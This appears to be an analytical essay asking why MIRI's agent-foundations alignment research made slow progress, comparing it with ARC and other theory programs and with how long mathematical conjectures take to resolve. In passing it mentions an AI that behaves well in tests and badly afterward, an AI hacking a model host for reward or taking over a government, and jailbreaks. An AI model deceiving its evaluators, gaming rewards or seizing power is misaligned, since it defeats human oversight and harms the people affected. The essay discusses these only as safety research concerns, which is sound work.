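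Still, the people who understand a problem best may be the first to see that a plan is hopeless. Vaniver, a LessWrong user, compared the situation to building a bridge to the moon. Engineers who develop stronger metals can build taller towers and feel that they are making progress, but the moon moves relative to the Earth, so no bridge could stay attached to both. The analogy is a fair warning against trusting steady progress. But a pessimist who has misunderstood the problem would sound just as confident, so outsiders would have to examine the argument.

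Several people who knew MIRI's theory well drew milder conclusions or kept working on it. Garrabrant gave his estimate of four researchers in late 2021, within months of Yudkowsky's "Very grim," and thought the slow progress called for only a modest change of mind. In August 2024, after a little over a month out of work, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he was mostly taking a break from worrying about money to get back to his research. The learning-theoretic research that Kosoy leads also continued. ALTER (2024), an Israeli AI safety organization, reported that its American sister project had recently hired Appel, Kosoy's co-author on infra-Bayesianism, while MIRI was moving away from mathematical work.

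These researchers had spent years on the subject and built careers in it, which gave them personal reasons to stay hopeful. People may also keep working on a problem they have little chance of solving if the stakes are high enough. So their persistence shows only that people with close knowledge of the program did not all conclude that unenhanced researchers should stop, not that they expected to succeed in time.

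Other critics thought MIRI was blaming the difficulty of alignment for the failure of its own approach. In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, complained that MIRI's founders had chosen research only indirectly related to alignment. When that research went badly, he said, they dismissed everyone else's work and didn't seriously try to align the neural networks people were building. Shimi later apologized for the comment's aggressive tone and uncharitable framing, but said the underlying issues still mattered to him.

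Another researcher answered Shimi with a medical analogy. A doctor trying to cure aging might be offered many treatments for cancer. Even if they work well, the doctor can complain that they leave aging untouched. Yudkowsky could likewise accept that methods for today's AI systems work and still deny that they would control a superintelligence. More recently, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* treats an AI takeover as plausible but argues that Yudkowsky's case for a probability above 98 percent doesn't stand up to scrutiny.

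A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy counted only about 10 to 20 people who had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of whom shared the same basic assumptions. Shared assumptions can hold back talented people. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but, unlike Einstein, never gave up the old picture of space and time. If MIRI's researchers and leaders shared a similar mistake, the researchers would have made slow progress and the leaders would have become pessimistic, even if someone with different assumptions and no more talent could have solved the problem.

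## Was the missing ingredient contact with working AI systems?

A lack of feedback probably explains part of MIRI's slow progress. Its researchers could often check whether a proposal met a mathematical condition, but they had almost no way to find out whether meeting the condition would help with alignment. They needed a way to test that specifically, not just access to AI systems.

### Why feedback matters

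Theories improve when something can show that they are wrong. Suppose each idea a team tries has a 10 percent chance of being right, so the team needs ten tries on average. That will take about ten months if each test takes a month, but thirty years if each test takes three years, roughly as long as MIRI's private project lasted. With three-year tests, a more talented team whose ideas were right 30 percent of the time would still need about ten years.

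In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy thought safety research was most promising when "closely coupled with cutting-edge capabilities research," meaning research that makes AI more powerful. It said this view rested mainly on its own and its advisors' intuitions. It also hoped MIRI's work might improve because some staff were turning to machine learning, though it suspected MIRI would have less of an advantage there.

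Experiments can quickly end an unpromising line of research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a trained network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an update in which the team reported negative results for these tools on practical tasks and gave the research a lower priority. MIRI's theorists could not have run a comparable test to find out that a concept was useless in practice.

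### Aiming a rocket without Newton

MIRI replied that people may need the right concepts before they can do useful experiments. Yudkowsky made this case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue MIRI published in 2018. It takes place in a world with airplanes but without calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there. Alfonso, who believes the Sun circles the Earth, tells her to test some fins with airplane engineers and let the pilot steer.

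Beth is instead studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. She agrees, but she thinks anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it worries her that nobody can solve it. The problem is also simple enough to have a definite answer, whereas once her colleagues allow for air friction and changing thrust, they can't even prove that a rocket won't fly around the Earth in a square.

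The solution shows what she hopes to gain. A dropped object falls about 4.9 meters in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by the same amount over about 7.9 kilometers. A cannonball fired level at 7.9 kilometers per second therefore falls as fast as the ground curves away, and never lands. Someone who understands this knows what an orbit is and can begin to work out a path to the Moon.

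The cannonball stands for MIRI's work on agents that trust their successors. Beth also defends mathematics as a source of feedback, because a precise claim about a simple case can at least turn out to be false. When she tells designers that their rocket might miss, they reply that it won't, and their plans are too vague for anyone to prove them wrong.

Nate Soares gave another reason for not relying on experiments. A Go program reasons only about a Go board, so nobody has to fear that it will take over the world, however much computing power it has. Some alignment problems may arise only in a system that reasons about the world as a whole, and the AI systems of 2018 were poor places to look for them. But he thought 2018 was an unusually good time for alignment theory, because contact with an active practical field tends to produce ideas.

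The rocket story is persuasive partly because readers know that Newton was right. Beth doesn't know that, and she admits the cannonball may teach her nothing. Newton also had plenty of data, though no rockets. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as the ground is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should fall 1/3,600 as far in a second as an apple does, or about 1.4 millimeters. This matches the Moon's orbit.

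The story is therefore a good argument for working out a theory before building the machine, but not for working without data. For a theory of agents, the data might come from the people, bacteria and markets that Wentworth wanted to study, rather than from the Moon and planets.

A correct theory would also leave a lot of work undone. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* notes that the detailed mathematics of spaceflight developed mainly from the 1930s onward, and that engineers had to solve many other hard problems to reach the Moon.

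### What Faraday, Maxwell and Einstein had to go on

Faraday, whose notebooks Soares likened to MIRI's unfinished ideas, was one of the great experimenters. In 1831 he wound two coils of wire around an iron ring and connected one to a battery. A current appeared in the other coil only for a moment, when he connected or disconnected the battery. His notebooks record thousands of observations like this, and any theory of electricity had to account for them.

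Maxwell had good data too. In the early 1860s he used other people's electrical measurements to calculate how fast waves would travel through the medium he imagined. The answer was within 2 percent of the measured speed of light, which was strong evidence that light is an electromagnetic wave. If the two numbers had been far apart, he would have known that something was wrong.

Other physicists knew about the same experiments as Faraday but explained them with forces acting directly across empty space. Faraday's idea that a field fills the space took unusual insight, so his case supports Soares's view that a few people with good intuition can be ahead of everyone else. It gives less support to the hope that they can get ahead without experiments.

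Einstein is a better precedent for working with little data. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that he found general relativity, his theory of gravity, mostly by thinking hard. They concede that "he had empirical evidence," but say he needed only faint hints from it. They think most scientists give up a favorite theory only after evidence has repeatedly contradicted it. They also point to the alchemists, who regularly and wrongly believed they had learned to make gold.

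Einstein had few hints from observation, but they were precise. Experiments had shown to high precision that objects of different materials fall at the same rate. Astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated this extra rotation from an early version of his theory and got 18 seconds. The final version, in November 1915, gave 43. Einstein later listed the mismatch among his reasons for giving up the early version.

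He also knew that his theory had to agree with Newton's wherever gravity was weak, because Newton's theory worked well there. MIRI had no equally successful older theory of agents to recover as a special case. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, comes closest, but the problems on MIRI's agenda were largely about cases where it fails.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people more able than Einstein could manage with even less evidence than he had. If so, whether MIRI lacked feedback or ability depends partly on how we describe the problem, since abler researchers would have needed less feedback. But Einstein had some evidence, so his example can't show that anyone could manage with none.

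Soares's mathematical precedents suit MIRI better. He credits Archimedes with useful work in calculus long before it became a formal subject, and Archimedes could check his results by proof. Soares also mentions Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who put calculus on firmer foundations in the 1820s. By then people had been getting right answers from calculus for well over a century, so Cauchy knew what his definitions had to preserve.

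### A theory group that found a test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, is the most useful comparison with MIRI. It also employs mathematically gifted theorists, and Christiano helped write MIRI's papers on FairBot and reflective oracles.

ARC's early work was also hard to test. One problem it studied was how to get an AI to report what it knows. Suppose a system predicts what a bank's security camera will show, and a burglar tampers with the camera. The system may correctly predict that the picture will look fine, even if it has in some sense worked out that the picture is false. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says the idea made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current systems.

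ARC then took up the more specific goal of predicting a neural network's average behavior by analyzing its structure, at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same computing power. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a researcher who first interned there in 2022 describes progress in 2025 as the fastest since that internship and gives most of the credit to the new goal.

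The goal matters for safety because a catastrophe may be too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a system causes one only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18, so seeing one would take about 10^18 random tests. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with a few million tests in all, and multiply the results.

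ARC's researchers also don't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network gives the same answer on a hundred inputs, they don't expect that answer on the next input unless something in the network's structure explains the pattern. The rule is strict because a deceptive AI might behave well in every test and badly afterward.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reached the goal for one simple kind of network. A single ReLU, for example, is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. If its inputs follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, a short calculation shows that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating that average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

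In a whole network, the units' outputs depend on one another and stop following a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore track the outputs' averages, correlations and some measures of departure from a bell curve, one layer at a time. They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth and sufficiently precise estimates, their best method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method beat sampling across computing budgets that differed by a factor of ten million, and in some cases its advantage was more than 100-fold.

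These networks were untrained, with random weights, so ARC did not get this result by studying working AI. Its earlier work with trained networks was less encouraging. In *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton's team at ARC tried to estimate the chance of rare outputs from small language models. Methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling, but the best black-box methods did better still. The team then moved to theory about simpler networks.

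ARC's best-understood progress therefore came from having a score. Its researchers could compare each estimate with the right answer and see how much computing it had taken. A clear score also makes it easier for others to help. Michael Winer, writing for ARC in 2026, calls this part of the research extremely parallelizable and well suited to academics who know different kinds of computation. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. MIRI's agenda was much harder to divide up, so a lack of feedback may also have limited how many researchers MIRI could use.

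The parts of ARC's plan without a score have gone more slowly. To predict what a trained network will do, ARC has to find and describe the structure the network has learned, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type. He says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag." ARC also hopes to detect when an AI gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but according to Winer nobody has yet stated this goal as an exact conjecture. He expects it will be years before ARC can test its ideas about what to align an AI to.

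In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Because the bet is specific and falsifiable, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months if it is failing. MIRI's researchers never had as good a chance of learning early that they were on the wrong path.

ARC's faster progress in 2025 is evidence for the feedback explanation, but it isn't a controlled experiment. A member of ARC judged the speed, the new goal may just have been easier, and the researchers had several more years of experience. Suppose, for illustration, that a group like ARC would report such a speedup 70 percent of the time if this kind of research had been slow because it lacked feedback, and 35 percent of the time otherwise. The earlier worked example gave the feedback explanation a probability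 of about 15 percent based on slow progress alone, and ARC's report would raise that to about 25 percent.

MIRI's private project of 2017 to 2020 stalled even though its researchers tested their intuitions in code, which shows that writing software isn't enough. Outsiders can't tell whether those tests provided feedback comparable to ARC's score. If they did, the stall is evidence against the feedback explanation.

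### Theories with and without trained networks

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism, gets its feedback from proofs. A standard measure in learning theory is how much reward an agent loses compared with one that knew its environment from the start. Kosoy and Appel can therefore tell whether a new theorem is stronger than an old one, and their 2025 bounds are progress by this measure. But they can't tell from a proof whether the agents they describe resemble any AI that people will build. Both have worked with MIRI, so the comparison is between people of similar background.

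Computational mechanics, a theory that began in physics, concerns what an observer has to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues applied it to transformers, the type of network behind language models. They generated sequences of symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's beliefs about the current state are three probabilities that add up to 1, so each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle. The points the observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that the same fractal would appear in the internal activity of a transformer trained to predict the next symbol. The prediction could easily have failed, but they found the fractal when they trained a small transformer.

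Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, relates learning to how much a network's weights can change without making its answers worse. If the error grows as *w*², where *w* is the change in a weight, the weight can move by 0.01 before the error passes 0.0001, but if the error grows as *w*⁴, the weight can move by 0.1. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, learning in Watanabe's idealized setting favors those with more of this slack. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues measured the slack in small transformers during training and found that it changed in stages that matched the appearance of new skills, such as knowing which words often follow one another.

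| Research | What can show it wrong | Results by 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations | Proofs and counterexamples | Logical induction, cooperation between programs | A test of whether the results help with alignment |
| Kosoy's agenda | Proofs and counterexamples | Bounds on losses while learning | A link to AI systems in use |
| ARC since 2025 | Proofs and scored estimates | Better estimates than sampling for random networks | A method for networks that have learned something |
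| Computational mechanics | Measurements inside trained networks | A confirmed prediction about small transformers | A practical use in aligning large systems |
| Singular learning theory | Measurements during training | Stages of learning in small transformers | A practical use in aligning large systems |

The theories tested on trained networks led to confirmed predictions about real networks within a few years, while agent foundations never produced any. But those predictions concern what a network has learned, which researchers can measure. It is harder to see what measurement could show whether a definition of corrigibility is right. None of the five has yet produced a way to align a powerful AI, so the groups with more feedback are ahead mainly in knowing which of their ideas are sound.

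### Did the experimenters choose easier problems?

Experimental alignment research has moved faster than theory partly because researchers can choose problems that are easy to measure. In its work on automating alignment research, the AI company Anthropic says it chose to reduce known failures, such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), partly because public benchmarks already measure them. It contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting an AI to report what it knows, the problem ARC found hard to test.

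MIRI's researchers would probably have published more results if they had switched to problems like these, but that wouldn't show they could have solved their original problems faster. The switch might still have been wise. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. On that estimate, methods developed mostly by experiment will probably not hit a fundamental barrier before then, though he thinks developers could still apply them badly.

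Christiano also doubts that watching the methods fail would show anyone how to fix them. He sees no conceptual difference between an AI that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to earn a reward and one that tries to take over the US government. The second would be the same behavior from a smarter system. If he is right, researchers have already learned most of what they can from such failures, and they need better ideas more than further examples.

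The feedback explanation fits MIRI's work on the shutdown problem least well, because the researchers could tell that each design failed and still didn't find one that worked. Perhaps their requirements were wrong, and only experience with working systems could have shown that. Otherwise, the difficulty of the problem or a lack of ability explains this failure better than a lack of feedback.

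## Did the way MIRI recruited and worked hold it back?

The way MIRI recruited and worked probably slowed its progress somewhat. It drew many of its researchers from one small community, and they were usually young and had little supervision. But MIRI also showed its research problems to dozens of outsiders, most of whom went on to do something else.

### How people found the program

Many people came to agent foundations through the rationalist community, which formed around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. Garrabrant and Demski met through it, and Sam Eisenstat also started out in a local LessWrong group. In *MIRIxUW workshop report* (2015), Eisenstat describes meeting three others in February 2015 to discuss papers on logical uncertainty and decision theory. He attended a MIRI workshop that May and was on MIRI's staff by the end of 2017.

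Strangers could also apply to MIRI's workshops. In the second half of 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications and judged 60 of the applicants promising. Of those 60, 23 attended a workshop that year, and MIRI had had little or no earlier contact with about half of the 23.

These people were bright but inexperienced. Of the 35 researchers who attended in 2013, 15 had a doctorate (nine in mathematics) and three held faculty posts. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. MIRI concluded that it needed more experienced participants, who would know related results and which research tactics tend to work.

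In 2015 MIRI held six short introductory workshops on its agenda. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 40 outsiders who attended, among them a physicist from the Perimeter Institute and a philosopher from Oxford. Three of the 40, Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat, later became the core of the agent foundations team. But Garrabrant and Demski had already visited MIRI in 2014, so the workshops brought in very few researchers who stayed.

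MIRI also ran a yearly summer program with the Center for Applied Rationality. The 2019 program lasted about two weeks and combined rationality training, an introduction to MIRI's view of AI risk, and several days of research. According to MIRI (2018), applications rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places the next year.

The main researchers were mostly graduate students, recent PhDs and software engineers when they arrived. Garrabrant came from UCLA, Demski from the University of Southern California and Fallenstein from Bristol, while Soares had worked at Google. MIRI had no senior mathematicians on staff to give them the supervision that Open Philanthropy's advisors considered very important.

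### The right taste

MIRI had long relied on what Nate Soares called "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician." In 2018 he admitted that it had also required an "extremely close fit" on research taste, meaning a sense of which questions and answers are worth pursuing. Such a requirement slows hiring, because if one able candidate in ten has the right taste, MIRI has to find forty to hire four.

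MIRI had a reason for being so selective. In 2013 it observed that people who treated its problems as ordinary mathematics could work all day on something very close to what it cared about without producing anything useful. When no experiment can show which direction is promising, an institute has to rely on its researchers' judgment, and it naturally hires people whose judgment it trusts. But researchers who all share the same judgment are unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

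Soares also noticed that some people who found MIRI's outlook strange at first came around after months or years of exposure to it. He hoped this happened because the outlook was right, not because "we all got tricked by false-but-compelling ideas." People who never came around would usually have left or stayed away, so the remaining staff would tend to agree with each other whether or not the outlook was right.

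### Writing that put off specialists

Perhaps the most common complaint Muehlhauser heard from the top researchers MIRI wanted to work with was that its work wasn't formal enough or clear enough to understand without a lot of effort. He had also found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. For example, researchers had been studying since at least 1966 how to get agents to cooperate with others like themselves. Muehlhauser thought this older work showed that MIRI could present its problems in terms academics would accept, though he didn't think it had solved them.

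Five years later, Soares apologized for his academic papers, which he said poorly explained what he had been confused about. He knew of no AI journal or conference that would welcome a paper whose main achievement was to make its authors less confused. He also defended working apart from the field. He wrote that scientists in the early stages of a subject have often been solitary, perhaps because this spares them from constantly translating new ideas into other people's language.

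Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, MIRI's manner drove away potential critics and collaborators and made the whole field smaller. This was a funder's impression, and nobody counted the researchers who stayed away.

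### What former staff say

*Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* is the most detailed account of working with MIRI's senior people. It describes a small team that Soares mentored from September 2022 to September 2023, separate from the agent foundations team. Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett started the team, and three others joined later. They first studied the "sharp left turn," Soares's name for the danger that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations but its good behavior won't. By the end, they were studying idealized forms of goal-directed thinking.

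The team met with Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Assuming a five-day week, that averages more than three hours a week, which is a lot of a mentor's time. But the team could spend five weeks on an idea before hearing what he thought of it. Barnett says they often lost several months on work that Soares didn't consider promising.

Soares was also hard to disagree with. He became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood or taken a wrong approach, and Kwa believes this taught the team to object less. Kwa was afraid to raise all of his disagreements, though he thought Soares might persuade him on about a third of them. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they might help people build more capable AI. The team had to guess what he wanted while knowing only part of his reasoning.

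Soares's method for clearing up confusion was hard to pass on. He would find two intuitions that seemed to conflict, then work through examples and try to prove theorems until the conflict went away. In one exercise about free will, a driver passes a cliff and feels able to swerve off it, but in a deterministic universe the driver could not have swerved. Kwa saw only a confusion about the word "could." He got better at analyzing a conflict once he had one, but he never learned how Soares found conflicts worth analyzing.

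Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, had a much better time. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett pointed out that Gillen's first model couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to predict its own future planning, which unintentionally led the team back to Vingean reflection and logical induction. This suggests that those topics weren't just MIRI's own preoccupations, although everyone involved had already been exposed to MIRI's ideas.

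The table compares the accounts.

| Person | Period and project | What held the work back | What was good about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Kmett | Private research, from 2018 | Too little outside feedback on some of his own projects | He was happy at MIRI |
| Abram Demski | Agent foundations team, until 2024 | Secrecy | He chose to continue the same research |
| Thomas Kwa | Soares's team, 2022–2023 | Too few concrete problems, inexperience, poor communication | He learned to think more concretely about cognition |
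| Peter Barnett | Soares's team, 2022–2023 | Months spent on unpromising work | He became better at spotting flaws in alignment proposals |
| Jeremy Gillen | Soares's team, from May 2023 | Communication problems that roughly halved its speed | He learned more in six months than at any other time |

Kwa, Barnett and Gillen all thought the project failed as research. Nobody on the team had much research experience, and most had a year and a half or less. MIRI had identified the same weakness in its workshops nearly a decade earlier. But Kwa was sure that dropping Soares would not have improved the team's chances at the outset, since working with him was the point of the project. Kwa and his teammates also wrote their accounts before asking Soares for his side.

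In the table, only Demski describes the agent foundations team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he says highly secretive work left him somewhat burned out. He and his colleagues had assumed that if they found something good enough, "something would happen," but he never knew what. He thinks secrecy slowed the research significantly, though he notes that some people at MIRI disagreed.

MIRI published its work and held most of its workshops before 2017, so secrecy can't explain the slow progress in those years. Logical induction was developed during this more open period. Perhaps openness helped, but Garrabrant did most of the work on it with a handful of people he already knew.

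### Many outsiders looked, and few stayed

MIRI was less isolated than its critics sometimes suggest. John Baez, a well-known mathematical physicist, and Gregory Wheeler, a philosopher from Munich, came to its December 2013 workshop. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes a 22-day series of talks and workshops hosted with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended. In 2017 MIRI held a workshop on how its agenda related to Christiano's rival approach. It later hired established outside experts such as Kmett.

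Some visitors made real contributions. Will Sawin, then at Princeton and now a prominent number theorist, attended a one-week workshop in July 2013 with seven other people. The workshop's main result was the impossibility theorem he proved with Demski. Jan Leike attended workshops in 2013 and 2015, then worked with Taylor and Fallenstein on reflective oracles. But neither Sawin nor Leike made agent foundations his career. Jacob Hilton, who also visited in 2013 and 2015, later joined ARC.

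The attendance lists don't show whether these people turned MIRI down or never got an offer. If they turned it down, the charge that MIRI recruited too narrowly is weaker, because able outsiders had seen the problems and preferred to work on others. The charge is stronger if MIRI made few offers because it wanted people with a particular taste.

### Could MIRI have hired a leading mathematician?

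There is no public record of a serious offer to a mathematician of Terence Tao's standing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he talked to Tao about the importance of making AI safe. Others have proposed paying Fields medalists about $5 million for a year's work on the problem. In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that once it had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, it would put any further money into prizes for open technical questions, ideally $5 million. Its spending reached that range in 2018, but by then it was putting most of the growth into its private research.

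AI has since given mathematicians their own reason to take notice. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post by an academic mathematician, describes colleagues who are frightened because AI systems can now prove important theorems. Some are leaving for AI companies, and the post complains that several hadn't thought about the danger of extinction for even five minutes. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, left to work on safety at OpenAI. His move shows that a mathematician at that level can become interested in AI safety, but not what one could do with MIRI's problems.

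A commenter on the post asked whether MIRI's strategy of turning alignment into neat mathematical puzzles had ever worked. Sawin's theorem suggests it could bring in quick results, but the workshop lists suggest it rarely led to long commitments. Another commenter thought many of the problems were still too vague or too hard, and a working mathematician who had occasionally tried some of them agreed. One such problem is to work out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists, so researchers first have to decide what properties their answer should have, which takes philosophy as well as mathematics.

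Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, doubts that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. In his experience, people rarely keep hard questions open for years while still making progress on them. If he is right, wider recruitment would have helped MIRI very little. But he might also have reached this view if MIRI's taste was unusual and newcomers had different but good ideas about what mattered.

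Levine is trying the puzzle strategy again on a larger scale. While he wrote his survey of alignment problems for mathematicians, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, organized into eight research agendas. He has released them on a public site where mathematicians can work on them together.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

The team had no institution to move to when it left MIRI in 2024. Demski set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly, and several other former members looked for funding separately. But the field's meetings grew. The first ILIAD conference, on mathematical approaches to alignment, took place that summer. Longterm Wiki lists Critch, Wentworth and people from ARC, Carnegie Mellon, the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Melbourne among those expected at the second. Iliad's *Announcing* post for the third, in Berkeley in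 August 2026, advertised more than 100 participants.

A smaller series covers agent foundations itself. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited about 35 people to Carnegie Mellon for five days in March 2026. Iliad also trains newcomers, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who works there, has announced three more groups of fellows before the end of the year. Matt Dellago and others are starting AIXI Labs to study the ideal agent that MIRI's researchers often used as their starting point.

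Academics outside MIRI's circle have also taken up some of the problems, as in Duclaux and colleagues' computer-checked proofs about programs that cooperate and the work on logics that avoid Löb's theorem. MIRI or earlier researchers had already stated these problems exactly. Corrigibility and value learning are harder to hand over to outsiders.

The best-funded new home is Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group, founded it. Resolution is funding a range of theoretical and experimental projects, any of which could fail, and plans to automate as much of the research as it can. According to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will receive $108 million, plus $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing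 power. The whole grant would be more than three times what MIRI spent from 2015 to mid-2024. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had strong reservations about MIRI's research in 2016.

In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names the members as himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Four of the five had worked at MIRI. They are studying how minds form concepts and when one agent can trust another, and are looking for better foundations for game theory. Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. He and his colleagues joined partly to see whether AI can speed up their research.

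### Has the wider field moved faster?

It isn't clear that the way MIRI recruited and worked held it back. Since the team left MIRI, researchers have published new theorems on trust between agents, reflective oracles, infra-Bayesianism and program cooperation. But these mostly extend older ideas, none yet looks as important as logical induction, and nobody has solved any of the main problems.

Two years is also too short for a good test. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 people have worked on agent foundations full time since the team left, adding 24 researcher-years to MIRI's 50. Under Cotton-Barratt's model, with the same limits as before, this extra work would have about a 7 percent chance of solving a problem that MIRI had failed to solve. If MIRI's habits had wasted half of its effort, leaving only 25 useful researcher-years, the chance would be 11 percent. The lack of a breakthrough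 is therefore almost equally likely whether MIRI worked well or badly.

Resolution's team could provide better evidence, because it includes several of the same people, now at a new institution with more money and more colleagues. If they make much faster progress there, MIRI's way of working will look like a larger part of the problem. But they will also have far better AI tools than they had at MIRI, so it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the tools.

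## How long do foundational problems in mathematics and logic take?

Famous conjectures in mathematics tend to stay open for about a century, so a decade without a solution is normal even when very able people are trying. MIRI's researchers, though, were mostly looking for definitions rather than trying to prove statements that had already been formulated. Good definitions have often taken decades too. In 2026 AI systems began settling conjectures by the hundred, but it isn't clear that they can supply missing definitions.

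### The half-life of a conjecture

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports how long conjectures stay unresolved. In 2014 AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when people posed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020.

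Averaging only the solved conjectures would give too short a time, because it leaves out those still open. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 20 years and another after 80, while two more are still open after 50 and 120 years. The average for the two solved conjectures is 50 years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate also uses the open ones. Three of the four conjectures stayed open for more than 20 years. Only two can be followed as far as 80 years, and one of those stayed open longer. The estimated chance of lasting more than 80 years is therefore 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5 percent.

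In the real data, the share of conjectures still open halves about every 117 years, which Bergal describes as a half-life of roughly a century. An earlier paper, Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), covers 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. Its simplest model gives an open conjecture a 1 percent chance of being solved each year. The average wait is then 100 years, but the half-life is 69 years, because a few very long waits pull up the average.

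If half of all conjectures are solved within 100 years and the yearly chance never changes, the chance of a solution within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/100). This is 7 percent for 10 years and 13 percent for 20. A half-life of 117 years gives 6 and 11 percent for the same periods, and Hisano and Sornette's rate gives 10 and 18 percent. On any of these estimates, at least nine in ten famous conjectures remain unsolved through a given decade, although many of the world's best mathematicians have worked on them.

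If the six problems on MIRI's 2014 agenda had a half-life of 100 years, the expected number solved in a decade would be about 0.4, or about 0.8 if people worked twice as fast. MIRI's researchers solved a good part of one problem, logical uncertainty, which is compatible with either rate. About four people did that work, whereas the rate for conjectures reflects the efforts of everyone who tried to solve them.

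Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too little data for a firm estimate, partly because the number of mathematicians had grown so much. The rate of new conjectures also grew by about 2 percent a year, so most are too recent to have been open for long. Their best guess was that P versus NP had a 41 percent chance of being solved by 2024, and it was still open at the end of that year.

### Three problems from logic

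In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method that could decide whether any formula follows from the rules of logic alone. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed in 1936 that no such method exists. Turing first had to work out what a mechanical method is. He described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite list of rules, and he argued that such machines can do any calculation a clerk could do by rule.

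The rest of the argument is short in its modern form. If one machine could always determine whether any given machine will eventually stop, someone could build a second machine that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. That is a contradiction, so the first machine can't exist. A logical formula can describe a machine's entire run, so a method for deciding whether any formula is provable would also decide whether any machine stops, which is impossible.

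The decision problem took eight years, and Turing was 23 when he solved it. This is an encouraging case for agent foundations, because the solution depended mainly on one good definition of computability, and a newcomer found it. But Church had already proposed an equivalent definition, and Kurt Gödel wasn't convinced until he saw Turing's. A field's best judges can take a while to accept the right concept, which is a reason for caution about any early verdict on MIRI's concepts.

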